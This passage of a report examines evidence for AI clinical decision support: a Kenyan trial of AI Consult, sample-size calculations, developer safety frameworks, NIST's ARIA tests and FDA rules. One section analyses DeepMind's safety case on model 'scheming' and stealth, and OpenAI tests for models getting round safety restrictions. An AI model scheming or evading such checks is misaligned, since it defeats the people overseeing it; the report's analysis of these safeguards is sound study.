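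The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because the raw one mixes the tool's effect with differences between the clinics. But the result changes direction under adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. That is a reason not to treat 0.77 as a benefit that narrowly missed significance. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so some of that agreement comes from the method.

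Randomizing within each clinic, as Penda had done for the rollout, would probably have kept the groups more even.

### Better notes, and clinicians who ignored good alerts

The panel of family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they agree with the 2025 study, which used different physicians as raters.

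More specific checks found no such improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, counting no antibiotics as correct when none were needed. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it, and were no more likely to start treatment. The trial also found no clear difference in the diagnosis of malnutrition or in wrong prescriptions for malaria. Some of these groups were small, but none of the results suggests a large improvement that the trial narrowly failed to detect.

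The physicians then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel found no good reason for 487 of the 573 cases of partial compliance and 214 of the 232 refusals. A tool is unlikely to help patients much if clinicians reject good advice this often. However, the panel was judging from the notes, and clinicians who had examined the patients may have had reasons they didn't record.

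A sample of red alerts also leaves out the problems the model missed. In the 2025 study, the reviewing physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was green, so clinicians would be wrong to read a green tick as approval.

Six patients died during the trial and 27 went to hospital. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Among patients in the main analysis, 14 such events occurred with the tool and 17 without it. In their summary, the researchers call the assistance "safe", which is too strong. By the 3/n rule, finding no attributable events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate as high as one in about 1,560, or roughly 250 events a year at Penda. The researchers write later in the paper that the lack of a difference does not establish equal safety.

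The tool did not seem to burden patients or clinicians. Satisfaction was the same in both groups, and a typical consultation took 11 minutes in each. In the 2025 study, however, a typical visit took 16 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13 minutes for those without it.

### How many patients a small benefit requires

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of patients needed in each group:

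n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while keeping the chance of a false positive at 5%. Suppose the tool cuts failures from 2.0% to 1.6%, a reduction of one fifth:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300

The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

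| Change to detect | Patients per group, before allowing for clustering |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.74% | 42,600 |
| Hospitalization or death, 0.37% to 0.28% | 62,700 |

The trial's planners chose the first row and, after allowing for clustering and dropout, aimed for a total of 9,000 patients. They therefore designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians may ignore.

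Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient of that clinician adds less information than a patient of a new clinician would. To account for this clustering, the planners multiplied the sample size by a "design effect" of 1.5. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar their results are. With about 90 patients per clinician, a design effect of 1.5 implies that ρ is about 0.0056.

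This limits how much adding patients can help. Even if 52 clinicians each saw an unlimited number of patients, their group would provide no more information than 52 / 0.0056, or about 9,300, independent patients. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% requires 17,300 per group. A trial of this design would therefore need nearly 100 clinicians in each group however long it ran, and Penda employs only a little over 100 in total. To detect a benefit of that size, the researchers would have had to include clinics outside Penda.

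After seeing early results, the researchers had two outside academics calculate how many patients a trial would need to detect modest differences in hospitalizations and deaths. The academics estimated more than 100,000, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's senior authors, gives a figure of about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

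### What the missing benefit could mean

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures. That effect lies outside the 95% range, so AI Consult almost certainly does not achieve it at Penda. A smaller benefit remains possible. If the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, a trial with this much uncertainty would miss the effect about two times in three.

The 2025 study allows a rough estimate of the effect to expect. If treatment failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, by 13%, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74% (the third row of the table). With a design effect of 1.5, detecting that drop would take about 128,000 patients across both groups. So even if the reviewers of the 2025 notes were entirely right, the 2026 trial had little chance of confirming their findings. The trial's planners couldn't have used the 2025 result, since the two studies ran back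 to back.

The proportional assumption may well be wrong in either direction. Red alerts target the errors most likely to hurt someone, so preventing those could reduce failures by more than 13%. But most of the recorded errors seem to do no visible harm within two weeks. Reviewers found a treatment error in over half of visits without the tool, while treatment failed in only one visit in fifty. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves. For example, someone with a cold usually recovers even if the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic.

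The trial's outcome measure may also miss real benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She said he would have gone home without the alert. If his cold had then cleared up, the trial would probably have counted the visit as a success.

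Using return visits as a measure can even make poor care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate drug sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that persuades clinicians to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics could therefore lead more patients to seek a second opinion.

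A delayed benefit is harder to defend for the conditions that the trial checked directly. Treating high blood pressure might prevent a stroke ten years later, far outside the 14 days, but clinicians with AI advice did not find and treat more of it.

The tool may improve notes more than care. The general ratings of the notes rose sharply while the specific checks on diagnosis and prescribing stayed flat, as one would expect if clinicians mainly wrote better explanations of the same decisions. But better explanations can't fully account for the results, because the 2025 reviewers also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which affect the drugs patients are meant to take as well as the record. In the 2026 trial, clinicians with the tool spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, so some of what they did had changed.

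The control group may also have been too similar to the clinicians who had the tool for the trial to show the tool's full effect. The trial used the same network of clinics as the rollout, so some control clinicians had probably used the alerts in the previous weeks and learned from them. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which leaves fewer errors for software to correct than at a weaker clinic.

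If the trial's planners had first seen results from written cases, they might have expected a much bigger effect. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by nurses. The models scored between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5 for following medical guidelines, and the doctors scored 2.86. Most of the doctors had under a year's experience, and the five models did not include the one in AI Consult. The researchers ran this test after the trial had finished enrolling patients, so it couldn't be used to decide whether the trial should go ahead. It also measured models answering alone, while the trial measured clinicians who were free to ignore the AI's advice.

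AI Consult probably improved the records a good deal and care somewhat, with an effect on patients that is small and could be zero. Even a small effect may justify using it, because the model costs about 4 cents per patient. If the researchers' best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, a clinic would spend $8 in model fees for each failure avoided, plus the costs of engineering, coaching and clinicians' time. If the true effect is zero, the clinic would be paying for better records and would still have to watch for harmful advice.

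A more informative trial could enrol patients who are more likely to get worse, such as sick infants. If treatment failed in 10% of them without the tool and 8% with it, detecting the same one-fifth reduction would take about 3,200 patients per group, before adjusting for clustering, instead of 17,300. The result would apply only to similar patients, but these are also the patients most likely to be harmed by a missed diagnosis.

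## General-purpose models, safety cases and NIST's three-level test

Penda built AI Consult by adding its own instructions, screens and alerts to an existing OpenAI model, which people also use to write software and plan holidays. The advice tool in Kano worked in much the same way. Engineers call such a model "general-purpose" because its developer does not build it for any single job.

Under this arrangement, the developer can test for dangers that are the same wherever people use the model, such as whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. But the developer can't tell how well the model will work in a particular clinic, because it doesn't know what the notes look like, who will read the advice or what they will do with it. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that its model would misread a Kenyan abbreviation for "fair general condition". Whoever builds or adopts the tool has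 to find such faults by testing it in use.

The builder is at a disadvantage too, because it normally sees the model's answers but not how the developer trained it. The developer may also withdraw the model later or replace it with a new version, and a clinic's trial of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

Builders have some guidance for their share of the work. *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* (Center for Global Development, December 2026) introduces case studies based on a playbook for AI tools in poorer countries. The playbook helps organizations check whether a tool works as intended, whether it engages users and whether it improves outcomes. These questions correspond roughly to scenario tests, early live use and field validation.

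### What the developer tests before release

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. It addresses severe harm, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

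OpenAI first works out how each kind of harm could come about. It then runs tests that are easy to repeat on many models. These measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a higher tier of risk. Next it looks at evidence that takes more time and resources to gather, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model and tests by outside organizations. Finally, it judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If so, it records why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For many manipulation risks, OpenAI thinks measures such as monitoring after release work better than testing beforehand. Its method for assessing those risks is still at an early stage.

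Some of the tiers set conditions for release or development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards.

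These gates are less definite than a risk ratio or a count of failures. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work. An internal advisory group reads both and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. The company that wants to release the model therefore decides what counts as "sufficiently minimized", although a committee of its board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four external organizations that will work inside the company to assess its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring.

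OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). "Alignment" here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

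| Stage | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
| Before staff use | Tests alignment, including whether the model gets round safety restrictions, and replays records of staff coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave |
| Before public release | Runs more alignment and safety tests and reviews warnings from the period of staff use; for the most advanced models, also runs automated attacks, publishes the results and brings in outside testers |
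| After release | Looks for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model itself |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ, but testing before deployment, during training and after deployment is a common element. Google DeepMind tests at regular intervals against alert thresholds. If a model stays below a threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next test are also below the dangerous level.

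Staff use resembles early live use because people do real work with the model before its public release. But most of that work is typical of a technology company, such as coding, where an engineer will notice if the program fails to run. A nurse who asks about a dose may get no such sign of an error.

Pre-release tests also leave out the main risk of decision support, ordinary bad advice. A model could pass every review above and still recommend the wrong antibiotic. If it did so once a week in each of a hundred hospitals, total deaths might far exceed 50 without any single incident coming close to that number.

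A test score also has to be read differently when assessing danger than when assessing usefulness. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. But in the Oxford study of chatbots, members of the public did much worse using the models than the models had done alone. A hospital that treats a developer's score as a minimum will probably get worse results than it expects.

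### A valid argument with a weak premise

OpenAI wants developers to support their decisions with safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines in September 2026, while the company was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI believes that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning, or training through rewards for good results, of a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

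A safety case can have faultless logic and still prove little. A published one from Google DeepMind, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a good example because its argument is unusually clear. It concerns "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Simplified, it runs:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in.
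2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the first two statements are true, the third must be. Someone checking only for contradictions would find nothing wrong at this level. But a valid argument passes on every doubt about its premises. Its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so if uᵢ is the chance that premise i is false, then

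chance that the conclusion is false ≤ u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

If the argument has five premises that are each 95% certain, it guarantees only 75% certainty in its conclusion. If one premise is only 60% certain, the guarantee can't exceed 60%, however much testing supports the others. The conclusion may still be true for reasons outside the argument.

DeepMind's evidence was stronger for the second premise than for the first. For the second, DeepMind tested the model on tasks designed to reveal stealth and situational awareness. Its support for the first relied partly on the claim that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for that claim "threat modelling and examples", but according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the evidence was a short paragraph of analogy, with no worked examples or data.

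They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the normal checks.

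These failures were accidents, while the safety case is about a model with hidden aims. They still count against the claim about people under ordinary supervision, because a person who can cause a disaster by accident could presumably cause one on purpose. But the second counterexample, Knight Capital, is weaker than the reviewers suggest. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which starts at $1 billion of losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. The CrowdStrike failure does meet the definition, and one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim.

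### Four checks on a safety case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose four checks that separate these problems. They worry that developers under time pressure will rely on documents written with AI's help, which can seem coherent even when nobody properly understands them.

The first check is for internal coherence, which means that the parts of the argument fit together and support the conclusion. The check that found conflicting dosing rules in ONCOCIN was a coherence check. Barrett and colleagues also require the argument to be "sound", which normally means that the premises are true as well, so their first check overlaps with the second.

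The second check is "tethering", or whether the argument is tied to evidence and fact. DeepMind supported its premise about Gemini's abilities with experiments, but gave little evidence for its premise about human employees. Penda's audit of 100 early cases did provide some evidence, but too little to support any claim that harmful advice was rare.

Every safety case also contains simplifications. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for statements that are not strictly true but help people understand something. The third check is whether they are true enough for the decision at hand. For example, the standard pilot in the collision-warning simulations may be realistic enough for deciding which of two warning systems is better, if real pilots respond to both in the same way, but not for predicting how many collisions will happen. The Toronto kidney researchers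 unknowingly relied on a simplification that was not true enough when they treated archived images as equivalent to new ones.

The fourth check, external coherence, compares the safety case with what outsiders know. A disagreement doesn't necessarily invalidate the case, but someone has to explain it. A hospital that asked why Epic and the University of Michigan reported different accuracy figures for the first sepsis model would have learned how each had defined sepsis. Those definitions matter more on a ward than either figure.

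These checks can conflict with a team's wish for a tidy document. The team can make its argument more coherent by deleting an awkward finding, and only someone who compares the argument with outside evidence will notice.

### A safety case with no defined deployment

More fundamentally, the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell which system the argument covered, because DeepMind's paper did not specify whether the "model" was the language model alone or also included tools, long-term memory and filters. The difference affects the conclusion because a model with access to a company's computers can do more than one that only produces text.

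DeepMind wrote its safety case for "internal deployment" but did not specify which teams would use the model or for what. The reviewers could not tell whether this meant only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. Using the model to develop software for billions of phones would require much more evidence of safety than using it in a research experiment. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or had published it purely as research.

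The same omission would make a safety case for decision support almost meaningless. "This model is safe for clinical advice" could refer to use by a specialist checking a rare diagnosis or by a community health worker with no doctor nearby. Evidence that the model is safe in one of these settings would not show that it is safe in the other.

A safety case also needs to state when it would stop being valid. DeepMind argued that Gemini lacked certain abilities, but developers are working to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth because these also make AI products more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

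The six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, mostly from public documents and with little contact with DeepMind. The company may have a description of the system and its users that it didn't publish. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests at all, without which nobody outside the company could have found these gaps.

### A trial on an invented company

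Stephen Barrett led that review and the later study. Both use Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield helped develop for building and examining safety cases. In the later study, Barrett and colleagues tried their four checks on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and the risk is that the agent schemes and puts something dangerous into a robot. The team chose this risk partly because DeepMind's safety case was available as a starting point. Team members played the roles of the decision-makers.

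RobotCorp is in the same position as a hospital that buys a general-purpose model. It knows its robots and workers, but it needs the developer's evidence about the model. Barrett and colleagues use the term "component safety case" for an argument about the model that a customer could build into a larger argument about its own product. Developers do not currently supply these to customers, so a customer has to rely on published summaries or test the model from outside.

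In the exercise, applying the checks changed the decision, the design of the system and the argument for its safety. When the team could not understand one part well enough, it could sometimes make the problem easier by changing another part. The researchers regard this as their main finding. It is plausible and suggests that a company should start its safety case before it finishes the product.

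The second half of the method concerns the person who signs the decision. That person has to show that they understand the decision, the choice of how to frame it, the system in its setting, and the argument for safety. They must be able to explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise each one. They also list what they do not understand and whether it matters. The researchers devised tests for these abilities, but nobody took them.

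By the standards of this field, the study was a scenario test of a method, run by its developers. It shows that a motivated team can follow the method on a fictional case. It can't show whether the method leads to safer choices, because it had no comparison team working without the method and no real decision with results to check. In another paper exercise, the researchers applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to see how well it works under much greater uncertainty.

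### NIST's three levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a more practical way to join the developer's tests to the user's experience. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), takes finished chatbot applications and tests each one at three levels. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe what each level should find out:

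- Model testing uses a few scripted messages to confirm that the application and its safeguards work as claimed.
- Red teaming uses people who deliberately try to make the safeguards fail.
- Field testing uses people who try to get something done, and looks at what information they receive, how they perceive it and what they intend to do next.

NIST assumed that whoever submitted an application had already tested the underlying model thoroughly. ARIA therefore begins about where the developer's own work ends.

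*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The pilot had three tasks, each a proxy for a more serious risk. "TV Spoilers" tested whether a chatbot could discuss a series without giving away later episodes, which stood in for protecting dangerous or private information. "Meal Planner" tested whether it could adapt to different people's needs, and "Pathfinder" tested whether it would invent facts about travel.

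Seven trained annotators labelled 508 conversations between them, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable for its task. NIST (2025) published these examples:

| Level | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
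|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each is a different application doing a different task. The table can't show which application is safest.

In the first column, the travel application looked almost free of problems when it answered the script. It scored much worse when people attacked it, as expected, but also when they used it normally. Its score in normal use was closer to its score under attack than to its score on the script.

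Part of that rise could come from the scoring, because the annotators' questions for the human levels include some that the scripted level does not. Averaging only the five questions that appear at all three levels gives 0.72 for the script, 3.04 for the attacks and 2.13 for ordinary use, so most of the difference remains. The most likely reason is that the script covered so little. It contained five questions about a single weekend trip to Baltimore, while field testers could ask about any journey.

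The meal-planning application did worst on the scripted test. The eight scripted messages mentioned a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a $50 budget, and asked for burgers "the more raw, the better". Most people planning dinner have fewer requirements. A scripted test can therefore be too hard as well as too easy, so testers can't assume that an application will always do worse in real use.

The single scores also hide disagreements between annotators and users. Application A's field score of 2.36 is the average of 3.06 from the annotators and 1.67 from the users, who saw fewer problems in their own conversations. This gap is worrying in a task about false information, because users may not recognize a false statement. For the TV application, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58 from the annotators. The users reported no spoilers, but their score was high because they gave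 middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. A hospital would want to know whether a "risk" of 5 reflected dangerous advice or only an unsatisfying conversation.

The overall score in each example equals the worst of the three levels, which is sensible for safety because a good result on the script can't cancel a bad one with users. But the scores have no uncertainty ranges, so the gap between 2.88 and 2.36 may not reflect a real difference. NIST is working on ways to calculate uncertainty and is considering giving some questions more weight than others.

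### Why ARIA's field test is not field validation

Schwartz and colleagues accurately describe the conditions as "quasi-real world". NIST told the field testers to suppose that they wanted to plan a trip or a meal, so a wrong answer would not make anyone miss a train or eat something they were allergic to. People who face real consequences may check an answer more carefully, or may be too hurried to check it at all.

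Afterwards, the testers rated how likely they were to take the recommended trip or cook the recommended meal. These ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do. No comparison group planned the same trip with a guidebook or a search engine. ARIA can therefore show that a chatbot gave people false information, but not whether they would have been better off without it. In the terms used for medical and aviation systems, NIST's field test is a scenario test with users, like the Oxford chatbot study but without its comparison group.

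Results on the everyday tasks also may not predict how a model handles the risks those tasks stand in for. NIST uses substitutes because it can't responsibly run tests with real private data, and because it can reuse them for years. But a developer may have spent months training its model to refuse questions about pathogens and no time training it to withhold the ending of a television series. A chatbot might reveal the ending but refuse the pathogen questions, or the reverse. Evaluators would have to test both in at least some applications before assuming that one result predicts the other.

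ARIA is still useful to developers of decision support because it tests the same application with scripted prompts, deliberate attacks and ordinary conversation before anyone depends on it. The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST published on 18 September 2026, outlines the components of such an evaluation and moves beyond the pilot's three tasks towards a plan that can be applied to other AI applications. A hospital could replace the pilot's imaginary holiday with cases from its own wards, and the volunteers with its own nurses. To learn whether the tool helps, the hospital would also need to include nurses who work without it and record how patients recover.

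## What the law requires before use

NIST's ARIA programme is voluntary. The compulsory tests depend on the country and the software's purpose. American medical device law, the European Union's AI Act and American weapons procurement law all require some testing, but at different stages and by different people. None of these laws normally requires proof that people make better decisions with the software's advice than without it. Aviation authorities have separate equipment standards for collision warnings.

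### Decision support that the FDA leaves alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress took some decision support out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exemption. According to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software must meet four conditions to qualify:

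1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The maker of exempt software does not have to show the FDA any evidence before release.

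The FDA interprets the fourth condition as excluding urgent advice, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The agency would not regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The Toronto kidney model would count as a device because it analyzes ultrasound images. A tool like Penda's, which comments on a clinician's notes, might qualify for the exemption if its advice was not urgent and it explained its reasons.

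The 2026 guidance loosened the restriction on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still counts as a device, but the FDA will not enforce its device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. MYCIN did much the same, although its advice on meningitis would probably be too urgent to qualify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that Congress had not imposed.

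The exemption rests on the idea that professionals who can see the reasons for advice will reject bad advice. The Kano study is evidence against relying on this. Health workers in the study had time to revise their notes, yet they were almost as likely to follow an unhelpful suggestion as a helpful one. The FDA discusses people's tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, and says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition. But the condition is about whether professionals can review the advice, so a developer can meet it without showing that they catch errors.

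### Clearance by similarity

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a three-part scheme for evaluating medical software in 2017, and the FDA adopted it as guidance that year. For a sepsis alert, the parts would be:

- **Valid clinical association:** research links the software's score, or the measurements behind it, to sepsis.
- **Analytical validation:** the software reliably turns its input into the correct output.
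- **Clinical validation:** the output is accurate enough for its intended use in the patients it is for.

A model can pass one part of validation and fail another. Ultrasound images show swollen kidneys, and the Toronto model was accurate on its archive, but it could not handle images in another file format. Analytical validation could have caught this if it had included a small set of PNG files. Developers can often do clinical validation with the records of past patients, so even the full scheme doesn't require field validation.

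The FDA withdrew this guidance on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes the agency's January changes as leaning towards deregulation. The practical effect may be small, because FDA guidance is not binding and the law on devices did not change.

That law provides three main routes to market. The most common is 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review, which requires its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest products need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI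 devices that reached the market between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 went through 510(k) clearance, 20 through De Novo review and 3 through premarket approval.

The amount of testing behind 510(k) devices varies. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the devices had a clinical test on past data and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial. The other 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate device.

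Small differences can add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose the first product catches 90% of cases, and each successor counts as equivalent if its rate is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. The fifth successor could catch only 80%, even though each one counted as equivalent to its predicate. The two-point margin is hypothetical, and many successors are better than their predicates, but comparing a device only with its immediate predicate would not reveal such a decline.

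### The count of 1,357 devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tried to measure how much clinical evidence supports AI devices on the American market. They included every AI device listed in the FDA's database and a catalogue run by the American College of Radiology, up to 5 December 2025. More than three quarters of the devices were for radiology.

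First, a program searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device and manufacturer names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Another program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and the researchers checked the numbers by hand. They then searched PubMed for papers linked to those numbers.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
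|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper calls all 34 trials prospective, but its own breakdown lists four as retrospective. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health in 28 trials, a process such as workflow in three, and an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life in three. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 had no more than 500 participants.

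Abulibdeh and colleagues list evidence their search would miss, including manufacturers' unpublished studies, unregistered trials, and FDA summaries they could not open. The search can also miss trials that began after the application for clearance, because the summary accompanies that application and can't contain a later trial's registration number. The PubMed search might find such a trial, but only if the paper's index entry named the product or its maker. The true number of devices with outcome trials is therefore probably higher than three.

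It is unlikely to be high enough to change the conclusion. In the earlier count, only six of 691 devices had a reported randomized trial. But a device without a registered trial may still have been tested, as the orthopaedic devices show. The analysis also had no comparison group of ordinary medical devices, so it can't show that AI devices are worse in this respect.

Abulibdeh and colleagues illustrate the danger with Epic's first sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment adviser that agreed with doctors in only 12% of stomach cancer cases in a Chinese study. Both products reached hospitals without FDA clearance, although the paper describes Watson as cleared. They are therefore better examples of what can happen outside the device rules than of problems that clearance fails to catch.

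### Why regulators might not demand outcome trials

For some devices, an outcome trial would add little. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber as accurately as a technician and does it faster, a doctor can use the number as before. The argument for skipping a trial is weaker for software that recommends a treatment, because its benefit depends on whether the doctor accepts the right recommendations.

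Outcome trials are also large. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a compulsory trial of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. Two groups of 1,000 could reliably detect a fall in bad outcomes from 10% to about 6.5%, according to the formula used for the Kenyan trial. They would be too small to reliably detect the halving of a 2% rate, the effect the Kenyan trial was designed to find. Many useful tools would fail to show a benefit in a trial of 2,000, and a regulator would have to decide what to do with them.

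Software may also change before a trial ends, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge. The developer would then have good evidence about a version that nobody uses. While a trial runs, patients also go without a tool that might have helped them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but patients do lose out from a delay if the tool works.

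These are good reasons not to require an outcome trial for every device before clearance, but they don't justify the near absence of such trials afterwards. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that insurers often cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, so a manufacturer that runs a trial takes a substantial risk for little gain.

### Examining generative AI like a doctor

Language models fit these rules poorly because users can ask them almost anything and the answers vary. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering an evaluation modelled on how doctors qualify.

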